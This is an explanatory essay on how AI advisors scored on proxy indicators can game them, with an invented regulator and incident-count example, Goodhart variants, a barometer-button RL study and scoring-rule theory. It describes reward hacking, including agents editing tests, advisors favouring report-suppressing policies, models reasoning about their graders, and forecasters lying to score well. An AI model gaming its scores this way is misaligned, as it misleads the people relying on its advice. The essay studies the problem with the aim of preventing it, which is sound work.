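# How AI advisors can game the indicators they are scored on, and what can prevent it

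## Why an AI advisor would be scored on indicators

An AI advisor is an AI system that recommends actions for others to carry out. The people who take its advice need a way to tell whether the advice was good. The results of a policy or strategy can take years to appear, so people have to judge the advice by indicators they can measure sooner. An advisor can then score well on those indicators even if its advice doesn't lead to good results.

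Suppose a regulator wants fewer serious AI incidents. It asks an AI system what to do, follows the recommendation, and scores the system on the number of incidents that companies report in the next quarter. The regulator is the *principal*, who asks for the advice, makes the decision and gives the score. The AI system is the *advisor*. The regulator actually cares about the harm that AI systems do over the coming years, which is the *outcome*, written Y. The reported count is an *indicator* (or "signpost"), written M, meaning a quantity or event that the regulator can observe soon and that stands in for the outcome. An indicator with only two states, such as whether or not a law passes, is a *milestone*.

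M and Y usually move together, since fewer incidents mean fewer reports. But a report also requires somebody willing to file it, and advice can change that willingness as well as the number of incidents. *Gaming* is raising the score through effects on the indicator that do not come from a better outcome.

### Why not score the outcome itself?

The plainest reason is that the results of advice often arrive too late to score the advisor on them. A rule that the regulator adopts this spring may prevent an accident in four years, by which time the advisor is several versions out of date. *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, groups AI forecasting by how far ahead the events are. AI systems can write, answer and settle questions about the next day's news in bulk, so training data is plentiful. There is much less data for events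 one to twelve months away. Beyond a year, according to the essay, there will be no ground truth to train on, which leaves human feedback. Much policy advice concerns outcomes that far ahead.

The delay that leads a regulator to use an indicator instead of waiting for Y also leaves it with little idea how well the indicator tracks Y. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, points out that when outcomes fall outside the period that can be measured, the relation between intermediate results and the final goal may be unknown. The paper's example is education. Schools are supposed to produce satisfied, employable, well-informed adults, but the results they can measure in time to act on are grades.

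The regulator also can't see what would have happened if it had taken different advice. If the count falls, the advice may have worked, or a large developer may have withdrawn a troublesome product that month. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) describes the same problem in government social programmes, where so much would have changed anyway, and so many other projects affect the same numbers, that often nobody can tell whether a project did anything. An indicator gives frequent readings instead of one late one, which lets a patient regulator average over many pieces of advice, but each reading still mixes the effect of the advice with everything else.

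Instead of measuring indicators, the regulator could have someone competent read the recommendation and judge whether it is good. Some evidence on how well this works comes from a similar problem, choosing research projects. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. On 92 pairs, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' label 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts. No other model did reliably better than chance, which is 50%.

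The 77% also makes human judgement look more reliable than it is. Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals, with four researchers scoring each. Working alone, they agreed only 53% of the time on which of two proposals for the same question was better. Discussion in pairs did not raise overall agreement, which was 49%, though agreement reached 68% among judgements that the rater held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, and the 77% was measured on these easier pairs. This filtering is sensible for a benchmark, which needs clear answers, but a principal choosing between recommendations can't discard the close calls.

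Some of the raters' disagreements would probably also arise over policy advice. The raters had about six minutes per proposal before discussion, and a commenter on the forum post of *TASTE* thought the resources were too limited for a considered opinion. More time would presumably fix the disagreements that came from misreading, about 17% of them. It would do less for the 23% that came from different expectations about how the world works (such as whether a technique will generalise) or the 21% that came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. One would expect these last two kinds of disagreement over strategy. Using an AI judge instead introduces other errors. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and the models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question.

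Nobody ran the projects in TASTE. Its labels record what experts preferred, so the benchmark itself scores models on an indicator. The earlier *TastyBench* (2025) used the rate at which a paper gathers citations, and said that this was probably a flawed proxy.

Developers of automated research have faced the same choice and, in at least one prominent case, picked the indicator. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (August 2026) describes AI agents that each try to repair one fault in a model. An agent proposes a method, trains the model for about half an hour, checks it against safety benchmarks and tries again. One reason Anthropic gives for considering this work comparatively safe to automate is that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. Anthropic also concedes that these evaluations are only proxies for misalignment in the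 real world. Both statements seem right, so a principal who scores an advisor on a benchmark relies less on fallible human judgment but measures only a proxy for what they want.

### What earns the score

After choosing M, the regulator still has to decide how to score the advisor on it. *Movement scoring* rewards the advisor when the indicator moves in the desired direction after the principal follows its advice, so fewer reports next quarter mean a higher score. *Accuracy scoring* rewards the advisor for predicting the indicator correctly, whichever way it moves.

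Accuracy scoring and movement scoring can score the same good advice differently. Suppose the regulator's best option is to send inspectors into the companies. Inspectors find problems, so reports will rise for a while. Under accuracy scoring, an advisor can recommend the inspections, forecast the rise and score well when it comes. Under movement scoring, the same recommendation would lower its score. Accuracy scoring still isn't safe, because the advisor's advice can change the event it forecasts and because the formula, like the one for movement scoring, doesn't include Y.

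### How a score reaches the model

A number in a regulator's spreadsheet affects an AI system only if it somehow reaches the system, which can happen in three ways.

A developer can train a model on the indicator. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many recommendations, each receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of recommendation more likely. The model doesn't need to know what the indicator is or intend anything. If advice that reduces the number of reports scores well, training makes such advice more common. But a quarterly count yields only four scores a year, which is far too few to train on. The developer would have to pool cases from many principals, replay old cases, simulate cases, or use an even faster indicator, which would probably be further from Y.

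A principal or developer can also choose between models by their scores. The regulator might try five advisors for a year and keep the one with the best record. No weights change, but if one of the five happens to favour advice that discourages reporting, it is more likely to be kept. Developers routinely select among their own models this way. *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from the RLHF Book (a course on training models with human feedback), lists "which checkpoint ships", meaning which saved version of a model is released, among the decisions that rest on benchmark numbers.

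Somebody can also tell the model how its advice will be scored. If the instructions mention that the regulator will judge the advice by next quarter's count, a model with a strong habit of meeting stated criteria may aim at the count, while a model without that habit may carry on as before. Leaving this out of the instructions doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore scoring, because models sometimes raise the matter unprompted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model writes out reasoning, before it answers, about how somebody will grade or reward it.

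It matters which of these is at work, because deleting a line from the instructions won't remove a habit already trained into the weights. And a developer who never trains on the indicator may still use it to choose which new version to release.

### Where the worry comes from

The worry about relying on indicators is much older than AI advisors. Campbell stated it in 1976 as two "pessimistic laws": the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the harder people will try to falsify it, and the more its use will damage the activity it was supposed to track.

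Campbell's best illustration compares voting in Chicago with the census there. Voting had elaborate safeguards and the census had few, yet people trusted the census figures and suspected the vote. Campbell thought they were right, because votes decided jobs, money and power, so people had put great effort into corrupting them, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions until shortly before he wrote. The same paper includes the Soviet nail factory, now a stock example, which made the largest nails when judged by weight and the smallest when judged by number. Campbell fairly described the evidence as "predominantly anecdotal".

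The economist Charles Goodhart made a similar point about monetary policy at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975. Governments had begun to use the money supply to guide policy because past data showed it moving with things they cared about. Goodhart said that a regularity of this sort "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". According to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, he himself described the remark as a throwaway. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart’s Law?*, stresses that the regularity may have been real but dependent on the institutions in place when the data were collected, which means it can fail without anyone cheating.

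The most quoted version of Campbell's and Goodhart's laws is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paraphrase: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is catchier and much more absolute than the originals, which describe pressures and tendencies. Depending on how well it is chosen, a target can be useless from the first day or stay useful for years.

Campbell's cases concern people and institutions, and Goodhart's concerns economies made up of them. They are evidence that a gap between a score and its purpose creates an incentive to exploit the gap, but not that an AI system will do so. The idea does generalise beyond people, however. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the failure as over-optimisation, in which somebody uses a metric to improve a system to the point where further optimisation is useless or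 harmful. That description requires only something that optimises, such as a training procedure.

AI researchers usually call this result *reward hacking*, meaning that an AI system gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The textbook case is a coding system that edits the tests so that its broken program passes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, warns that OpenAI's newest model seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user meant.

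### An advisor's gaming needs a signature

The coding system in that example is an *agent*, which means it carries out actions itself. An agent with access to the regulator's incident database could similarly delete some rows. Deleting them would probably leave a trace in a log, and no official would defend it.

An advisor can suggest that the agency narrow its definition of a serious incident so that staff can concentrate on the worst cases. If an official signs off, perhaps after asking a lawyer, the count falls, even though the advisor can't change the database itself. Everybody has acted within their authority, and the stated reason may even be a good one, since an agency can define incidents too broadly. An investigator would later find an ordinary policy decision signed by an official.

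Leaving the decision to a human protects against crude proposals, because an official would not sign an order to delete rows of data. But the official may still approve advice that lowers the count and reads well. If a developer trains or selects on the indicator, advice that the official rejects cannot affect the result, so the process favours advice that both persuades the official and lowers the count. Advice can do both without preventing incidents.

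## When moving an indicator counts as gaming it

A recommendation can lower the regulator's count (the indicator M) through two causal paths. It can prevent incidents (the outcome Y), which in turn lowers the count, or it can lower the count through a path that bypasses Y. An advisor games the indicator to the extent that its score comes from the second path.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) makes a similar distinction for people who face automated decisions. It calls a person's response *improvement* when it raises their true quality, and *gaming* when it changes only the algorithm's decision. In its running example, a software company's screening algorithm favours applicants with many contributions to open-source projects. Applicants who learn this will contribute more. If contributing builds skill, the company gets better engineers.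 If skilled people simply tend to contribute more, the extra contributions don't make the applicants better engineers.

The incident count is like the list of contributions in the unlucky case, because incidents cause reports and not the other way around. Scoring on such an indicator doesn't always invite gaming, though. In a counterexample by Miller and colleagues, the algorithm looks only at a feature that has no effect on skill, and applicants become more skilled anyway, because changing that feature alone is harder for them than changing it together with something that does build skill. So the danger depends on which other ways of moving M are available and how easy they are. Miller and colleagues also proved that anyone who designs a score that rewards improvement must have solved a problem of working out what causes what, which a regulator hasn't done if it knows only that M and Y moved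 together in the past.

The definition doesn't mention intent. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), reward hacking often consists of optimising the objective exactly as specified. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes the gap between the proxy and the goal as a property of the proxy, not of the optimiser's intent. That is right about where the gap comes from, but how much of it an advisor exploits still depends on how hard the advisor searches and what it searches for.

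In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) used causal diagrams to study the narrower question of when an AI agent has an *instrumental goal* to tamper with its reward, meaning that tampering would serve its other aims. They distinguish tampering with the function that computes the reward from tampering with the information that goes into it. An advisor that persuades an agency to collect fewer reports affects that information through the agency's decision, and it can do so without having an instrumental goal to tamper.

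### The regulator's three options

The numbers in this example are invented. Companies have Y = 200 serious incidents a quarter and report a share r = 0.5 of them, so the reported count is M = rY = 100. The advisor can recommend one of three policies. Option A makes companies test their systems before release. Option B narrows the definition of an incident and adds paperwork to each report. Option C combines testing with a confidential reporting channel. Y always uses the original definition, so it still includes incidents that option B's narrower definition leaves out.

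| Policy | True incidents Y | Share reported r | Reported count M |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 200 | 0.5 | 100 |
| A: testing | 160 | 0.5 | 80 |
| B: narrower definition, more paperwork | 205 | 0.3 | 61.5 |
| C: testing, confidential reporting | 150 | 0.8 | 120 |

Rewarding a fall in M ranks the options B, A, C, the reverse of their ranking by true incidents. The advisor scores highest with B, the only policy that increases incidents, and loses score for C, which prevents the most.

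Logarithms separate the part of each change in M that came through Y from the part that came through r. Since M = rY, ln M = ln Y + ln r, so the change in ln M is the sum of the changes in ln Y and ln r.

| Policy | Change in ln M | Part from incidents (ln Y) | Part from reporting (ln r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0 |
| B | −0.49 | +0.02 | −0.51 |
| C | +0.18 | −0.29 | +0.47 |

Preventing incidents accounts for all of option A's score, and reporting accounts for slightly more than 100% of option B's. These splits use logarithms, which give the same result whichever change comes first. With plain subtraction, the split depends on the order. Under option C, for example, the count rises by 20. If incidents fall before reporting improves, the fall in incidents contributes −25 and the better reporting +45. In the opposite order, they contribute −40 and +60.

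The regulator can't do this calculation from its own records, because it sees only M. It would need an estimate of r from somewhere else.

The example also shows that whether a recommendation counts as gaming depends on the baseline. Option A involves no gaming when compared with no change. But it leaves ten more incidents a quarter than option C, so its whole advantage in score over C comes from lower reporting. The natural baseline is what would have happened without the advice, and by that standard an advisor that recommends A has gamed nothing. But if it passes over C because C would raise the count, the bypassing path has still kept the regulator from getting the better policy.

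Reward-hacking researchers have proposed other tests, most of which judge the score or the resulting policy as a whole. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls a reward misspecified if it does not preserve the true order of preference. The incident count fails this test, since it gets only one of the six pairs of rows in the first table right, by placing option A above no change. Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022 that a reward is *hackable* if it scores the worse of even one pair higher. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this definition does not settle whether the resulting policy does good or harm.

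*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a rival test from Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this test, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if maximising it leaves the true result worse than that policy would. If the reference policy is to change nothing, option B is worse by five incidents. Without option B, the advisor would choose A, and the result would be better than the reference. The test is sensible for deciding whether to use an indicator at all, but less useful for deciding how much credit a piece of advice deserves, because that requires splitting the score by path.

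### Four ways for an indicator to stop tracking the outcome

An indicator can fail without anyone gaming it. Manheim and Garrabrant divide the failures attributed to Goodhart's law into four variants, and only some of these require someone to respond to the score.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs whenever someone picks the top scorer on a noisy measure. In the simplest model, M equals the goal plus random noise, so a very high M usually means a good result and some luck. A regulator that keeps the highest-scoring of five advisors has partly selected for luck, and that advisor's score will probably be lower in the second year. This isn't gaming, because the advice doesn't cause the luck, though an advisor could make the effect worse by favouring gambles.

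*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selecting on an indicator leads to conditions where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits, so its readings stop matching the damage. Similarly, the regulator's belief that companies report half of their incidents is based on quarters with about 100 reports, so it is a poor guide to a quarter with three. An advisor can cause this kind of failure just by recommending something drastic.

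*Causal* Goodhart occurs only when somebody intervenes. For example, a regulator uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, then builds so many that they change the wind. This can happen even if the regulator understands the system perfectly. The intervention may act on a shared cause of the goal and the metric, on a link between them, or on the metric directly, as when a teacher alters grades. Option B acts on a link, because an incident enters the count only after somebody files a report.

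*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with goals of its own. One form, the cobra effect, is named after a possibly apocryphal story in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed the snakes. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the incentive adds the regulator's metric to the agent's existing goals. The agent then finds a cause of the metric that the regulator had treated as fixed, which is r in the incident example.

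The last two categories can overlap when an advisor chooses the policy and the regulator carries it out. Option B is causal Goodhart regardless of who proposed it, because the regulator's own order breaks the link between incidents and reports. It is also adversarial if the advisor recommended it because training or selection had favoured lower counts. An advisor with no such history could still recommend it by accident.

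### A learning algorithm that pressed the button

A learning system can also move an indicator even when nobody rewards it for doing so. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2021) tests this with a small simulation of a dog that wants to go for a walk. The dog earns 8 points for going out without a coat in sunshine and 4 for wearing a coat in rain, and loses 8 if it dresses wrongly for either. The weather on the walk follows the current air pressure 90% of the time. The dog can't observe the pressure, but it can read a barometer, which is also right 90% of the time and has a button that sets the reading to high. The dog loses one point each time it waits or presses the button. Pressing it doesn't change the weather, but it makes the next reading worthless.

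Ashton trained two standard reinforcement learning algorithms on this problem, ten times each. A2C learns only from what its current strategy does, while DQN learns from stored past experience. The best strategy was to wait for a high reading and then go out without a coat. A2C found it in all ten runs and averaged 4.15 points. DQN learned in all ten runs to press the button when the reading was low and then go out without a coat, and it averaged 2.05. When Ashton let DQN see the pressure, it found the best strategy every time. In a second version, pressure tended to persist, which made the view from the window a useful clue. DQN still pressed the button in every run and averaged 0.87 points, compared with A2C's 3.58.

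Ashton suspects that the error comes from DQN's memory, which doesn't record whether the button produced a high reading. Pleasant walks after genuine high readings therefore get mixed with wet walks after false ones. Ashton acknowledges that adding past readings and actions to the algorithm's input might fix the problem. Results from two small networks on a toy problem also can't show how often a modern language model would make this error.

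DQN wasn't gaming anything either. It was scored on the walk itself, which corresponds to Y, and pressing the button lost it points. It behaved as if a high reading brought good weather. If Ashton had rewarded high readings instead, pressing the button would have been the best strategy, and A2C would presumably have learned it too.

### Hard cases

Suppose the agency really has defined incidents too broadly, and a third of its reports are about chatbots that were slow to answer. Narrowing the definition is good advice and makes the count a better guide to harm. But the count also falls by a third that quarter while harm stays the same. An advisor that is scored on the fall has earned its score through the path that bypasses harm, so its advice counts as gaming under the definition of gaming used here.

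Calling this gaming seems unfair only if the word implies blame. Miller and colleagues note that people often use it that way, judging good and bad from the standpoint of whoever runs the system. Here it means only that the score is undeserved. The regulator can accept the narrower definition and apply it to last quarter's reports as well, so that the two quarters are comparable. This removes the undeserved score while keeping the good policy.

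Moving the indicator can also do good in itself. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic AI fails publicly and patients begin to refuse a tool that helps them. The regulator tracks the share of people who tell pollsters they are afraid of the tool. On the advisor's recommendation, the regulator publishes a clear and accurate statement. Fear subsides, patients return, and doctors miss fewer diagnoses. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (2023) points out that the usual notion of gaming assumes the altered features do not cause the outcome Y. Fear does cause Y here, so it would be wrong to dismiss the whole fall in fear as gaming.

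Most of the indicator's movement might still be gaming. If fear falls by 30% and missed diagnoses fall by 5%, the logarithm of the indicator has moved about seven times as far as the logarithm of the outcome. Under the sensible reading of the definition, the advisor gets credit for the improvement in Y, even where the indicator moved first, and the excess counts as gaming. The logarithmic split already works this way if r is the ratio of M to Y, because any movement in M that Y doesn't match shows up in r. The regulator should also check that the statement was true, since a false one might have calmed people just as well.

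Other policies prevent harm and hide it at the same time. In the invented example, a new option, D, imposes a large fine for every reported incident. Companies take more care, so Y falls to 160, but they also report a smaller share of incidents, so r falls to 0.4 and M to 64. Measured in logarithms, each effect accounts for exactly half of the fall in M. Laidlaw and colleagues' test would not count this as hacking, because there are fewer incidents than before. Yet option D prevents exactly as many incidents as option A and earns twice the score in logarithms, so training on the score would favour the option that also conceals incidents. It is therefore more useful to ask how much of option D's score comes from gaming than whether option D is gaming.

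The last case is an advisor that recommends option B because it sincerely takes fewer reports to mean fewer incidents. It still gains its score through r, so this is gaming too. People make a similar mistake about their own goals. Nguyen's *Value Capture* describes how a simplified, usually numerical version of what someone cares about, such as a step count or a citation rate, can come to dominate their reasoning. Nguyen attributes this to the advantage crisp measures have in private thought and public justification. Ashton's experiment is closer to evidence about machines than this account of people, though on a very small scale.

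An advisor's sincerity matters more for choosing a remedy than for deciding whether it gamed the indicator. An estimate of r might be enough to correct an honest mistake, but it would probably do little to correct an advisor whose training has rewarded lower counts regardless of how they came about.

### The case for pursuing proxies

Some philosophers would object that it is often rational to pursue a stand-in like M instead of Y itself. In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) observe that even mundane decisions may have large, unforeseeable effects on the distant future, and that trying to take those effects into account threatens to paralyse the person deciding. They distinguish between whether a choice is rational and whether the procedure for making it is rational, and argue that simple procedures that leave out the unknowable long-run effects are often rational.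 A regulator that can't observe harm four years ahead could make the same argument for watching a quarterly count.

Optimising a proxy can also be less harmful than Goodhart's law suggests. *Constructing Goodhart*, a 2019 forum post by John Wentworth, reports that if a proxy equals the goal plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, optimising the proxy more still improves the goal on average. Under this effect, called regressional Goodhart, the option with the highest proxy score tends to do worse on the goal than its score suggests, but it is still a sound choice.

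Wentworth argues, using the example of a Soviet nail factory, that the problem lies in the causal structure. The number of nails is a good guide to how many machines to buy, because machines affect the value of the output only through that number. It is a bad guide to the shape of the mould, which also affects the size of the nails. Similarly, the incident count ranks policies correctly as long as they don't change r.

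*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth 2026) gives a way to calculate when a proxy is worth using. *Ideal proxy loss* is the gap between the best available result and the result of maximising the proxy. Measuring the true goal is worthwhile only if it costs no more than this gap. *Actual proxy loss* is how much worse maximising the proxy is than leaving things as they are. In the regulator's case, maximising the score leads to option B, which results in 205 incidents, compared with 150 under the best option and 200 if nothing changes. The ideal loss is 205 − 150 = 55. The actual loss is 205 − 200 = 5, so the regulator would do better to ignore the advice. If it rules out option B, the score leads to option A, the ideal loss shrinks to 10 and the actual loss becomes −40, which is a gain. The regulator should then keep using the count unless it can measure true incidents for less than the value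 of preventing ten of them.

So the defence succeeds, but its success depends on which options are available and how hard anyone optimises the proxy. Neth illustrates the effect of harder optimisation with a world that contains only happiness x and beauty y, where resources limit it to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and neither can fall below zero. The best total is about 6.64, with 3.32 of each. Maximising happiness alone gives 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, which is slightly better than starting with 2 of each but much worse than starting with 3 of each. More generally, Neth argues that if the proxy leaves out something the world already has some of, and losing all of it would be worse than the status quo, then maximising the proxy eventually does more harm than doing nothing, though the result does not specify when.

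*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) presents a model in which a little information about the true goal is enough to build a proxy that beats the status quo if the optimiser's abilities are limited, but a sufficiently capable optimiser of the same proxy causes a catastrophe. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) adds that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. These arguments concern AI agents far more powerful than an advisor that chooses among three policies and needs an official's signature. Still, a more capable advisor will think of more policies, and some of them will resemble option B.

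The philosophical defence therefore justifies the regulator in watching M, but not in rewarding every fall in it. One compromise, which Neth considers plausible for public policy, is to pursue the proxy for a while and stop when things get worse. This doesn't require a full measurement of the true outcome, Y, but it does require knowing whether Y is rising or falling, and the effects may be delayed. Because outcomes are four years away, the regulator doesn't know which way Y is moving.

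## What different scoring rules reward an advisor for recommending

A regulator that can't safely reward every fall in the count needs a different scoring formula. Economists and computer scientists have worked out what advice various formulas reward when an expert advises on a decision and is then scored on what happens. Their results apply to any expert, human or machine, that maximises its expected score. A trained model may not do that, so the results show which advice a formula rewards but not how often a model will give it.

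### Giving the advisor shares

Suppose a company asks an expert to recommend one of several actions and predict its result. The company takes the recommended action, sees the result and pays the expert by a formula it announced beforehand. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask which formulas are *proper*, meaning that the expert can't expect to earn more than it would by recommending the best action and predicting honestly.

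They prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, the payment must have the form f × u − g. Here u is the utility the company actually gets, a number for how good it considers the result. The amounts f and g can depend on the utility the expert predicted, but not on the action it recommended, and f can't be negative. In effect, the expert pays g in total for f shares in the company's project, and each share pays a dollar per unit of utility. An expert that holds any shares wants the project to go well, so it recommends the best action.

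If the company offers more shares at rising prices, it can also learn how well the expert expects the project to go. The expert will buy until the next share costs more than it expects the share to pay. In one simple version, the expert earns m × u − m²/2, where m is the utility it predicted and u is the utility the action yields. If the best action will yield 10 on average, a prediction of 10 earns 50, while a prediction of 8 or 12 earns 48. An action that yielded 12 would earn an honest expert 72, so the expert still earns more by recommending better actions.

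No proper formula can strictly reward the expert for getting anything else about the result right, such as its variance or the probability of a particular event. If the company paid extra for those predictions, the expert would lean towards actions whose results are easy to predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that, with several experts, the company mustn't let any of them short its shares, since a short seller profits when the project fails.

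Movement scoring already has the form that the theorem requires. If the regulator gives the advisor one point for each report fewer than last quarter, the advisor holds one share in a low count. But this share rewards a drop in reports whether or not any incidents were prevented. A share in prevented incidents would earn the advisor 40 points for recommending option A (testing), −5 for option B (a narrower definition and more paperwork) and 50 for option C (testing and confidential reporting). A share in the count earns it 20, 38.5 and −20, so the advisor scores highest by recommending B instead of C.

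So the same rule rewards the advisor most for recommending option B. The theorem guarantees the recommendation that is best by whatever number replaces u, and option B is best for a principal that wants a low count. Adjusting the number of shares or their price can't change this, because every proper rule for M ranks the options by M.

Many practical scores don't even encourage good advice about M. For example, a bonus for bringing the count below 70 isn't linear in M. An advisor would earn more by recommending a gamble with an equal chance of leaving the count at 60 or 140 than a policy that reliably brings it to 75, even though the gamble's average is 100.

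Putting the regulator's real utility into the formula instead may not work. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, points out that people often can't write down their utility function, and that the rule can fail if the result changes the principal's utility or its ability to report it. The regulator also can't observe the harm for years.

### Paying for accuracy

Scoring an advisor on accuracy seems to avoid the need to define a good result. It uses a *proper scoring rule*, which gives a forecaster its best expected score when it reports the probabilities it actually believes. Under the logarithmic rule, for example, the score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The score is zero if the forecaster was certain and correct, and negative otherwise. If the chance of rain is 70%, a forecast of 70% scores −0.61 on average and a forecast of 90% scores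 −0.76. The rule works for rain because the forecast doesn't affect the weather.

Advice does affect what happens. Hudson restates an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010) in which a principal has two options, one that succeeds with probability 0.5 and one that succeeds with probability 0.25. The principal asks an advisor for both probabilities, takes the option with the higher forecast and applies the logarithmic rule to that forecast. The principal can't score the other forecast, because nobody sees whether that option would have succeeded.

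An honest advisor reports 0.5 and 0.25. The principal takes the better option, and the advisor's expected score is 0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.693.

If the advisor reports 0.2 for the better option, the principal takes the worse one. The advisor was honest about the worse option, so its expected score is 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562. Lying raises the advisor's expected score because a probable failure is easier to forecast than a coin toss. The advisor also risks no penalty for the lie, because the principal never tests the better option.

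Othman and Sandholm proved that no *symmetric* scoring rule gives a single advisor the right incentives if the principal always takes the option that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the principal doesn't have to say which ones it prefers. The share rule avoids this problem only because it rewards the advisor more for better outcomes, and so isn't symmetric.

The principal might instead ask for one recommendation, with a forecast for that action alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the Brier rule, another standard proper scoring rule, can then reward the advisor for recommending a bad action. In their version, the advisor earns twice the probability it gave to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squares of all its probabilities. Suppose the best action leads to any of m outcomes with equal probability, while a bad action always leads to the same bad outcome.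 An honest forecast earns 1/m on average for the best action and 1 for the bad one. With ten outcomes, the advisor earns ten times as much by recommending the bad action, even if it reports every probability honestly.

### Suppression makes the count predictable

The same thing can happen with an indicator. If the regulator had another option, E, to abolish incident reporting, choosing it would make the count zero. An advisor that recommended E could forecast zero with certainty and earn a logarithmic score of ln 1 = 0, the highest possible.

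To compare the other options, we assume that reports arrive independently at a steady average rate, so the count follows a Poisson distribution. Such a count typically differs from its average by about the square root of that average, which is about 9 for an average of 80 and 11 for 120. An honest forecast of the distribution has an expected logarithmic score of about −½ ln(2πe × average count).

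| Policy | Average count | Movement score | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 0 | −3.72 |
| A: testing | 80 | 20 | −3.61 |
| B: narrower definition, more paperwork | 61.5 | 38.5 | −3.48 |
| C: testing, confidential reporting | 120 | −20 | −3.81 |
| E: no reporting | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Accuracy scoring ranks the five options in the same order as movement scoring, even though it gives no credit for moving the count up or down. A smaller Poisson count varies less, so it is easier to forecast. The policy that prevents the most incidents ranks last under both rules.

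Part of this agreement depends on the Poisson assumption, and the gaps between options A, B and C are small. Suppose nobody knows how companies will respond to option B's paperwork, and the reported share is equally likely to drop to 0.3 or stay at 0.5. The count could then be about 62 or about 103, and option B's score falls to roughly −4.3, the worst in the table. So accuracy scoring rewards whatever makes the count predictable. Suppressing reports doesn't always do that, but abolishing reporting makes the count completely predictable.

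This also weakens the case for accuracy scoring in the example where it looked strongest, sending inspectors into companies. Inspectors find things nobody expected, so the advisor would probably score better by recommending something with more predictable results.

### Forecasts that change the event

In all these examples, the advisor affects the result through the principal's choice. A forecast can also change the event it describes more directly, which researchers call *performative prediction*. Inflation forecasts, for instance, change what people buy and therefore change inflation.

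Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the real chance is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. No forecast can be right, because any forecast above 70% triggers the care that lowers the chance to 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 90%. A forecast of exactly 70% scores best because it is the closest the forecaster can get to 90% without triggering the extra care, so these patients don't get the care and 90% of them die.

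The unit could ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, so that its reaction no longer makes them inaccurate. But this creates Othman and Sandholm's problem. A 90% chance of death is easier to forecast than a 20% chance, so the forecaster scores best by reporting 90% without extra care and something higher with it. Extra care then looks useless, so the unit doesn't provide it.

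A forecast can also come true because people believe it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers then decide whether to withdraw their money, and their response would make a published forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% exactly right. Under the quadratic rule, which is equivalent to the Brier rule, the 60% forecast scores 0.52 and the other two both score 0.82, so the AI does equally well whether its forecast leads to a 10% or a 90% chance of a run.

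The best-scoring forecast is often inaccurate. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, it almost never matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is released. In their simulations, errors above 5–10% were common. For yes-or-no questions, they found scoring rules that make the error as small as the principal wants, provided the forecast's influence on the outcome has a known limit. They proved that no rule can do this for questions with three or more answers.

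Audits reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models a forecast that pulls the true probability towards itself. If the probability starts at 70% and moves a quarter of the way towards the forecast, the forecast that scores best on average under a quadratic rule is 80%, which raises the true probability to 72.5%. A penalty for failing an audit brings the best-scoring forecast closer to 70%, but no finite penalty brings it all the way there.

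Chan proposes paying the forecaster a flat amount, so that only the audit penalty depends on its forecast. In the model, the forecaster then does best by reporting honestly. But the auditor must be able to tell how far a forecast was from the truth, which is hard if a wrong forecast looks as plausible as the right one. Chan also says it is unclear how to impose an audit penalty on an algorithm.

### Ways to get honest forecasts, and what they cost

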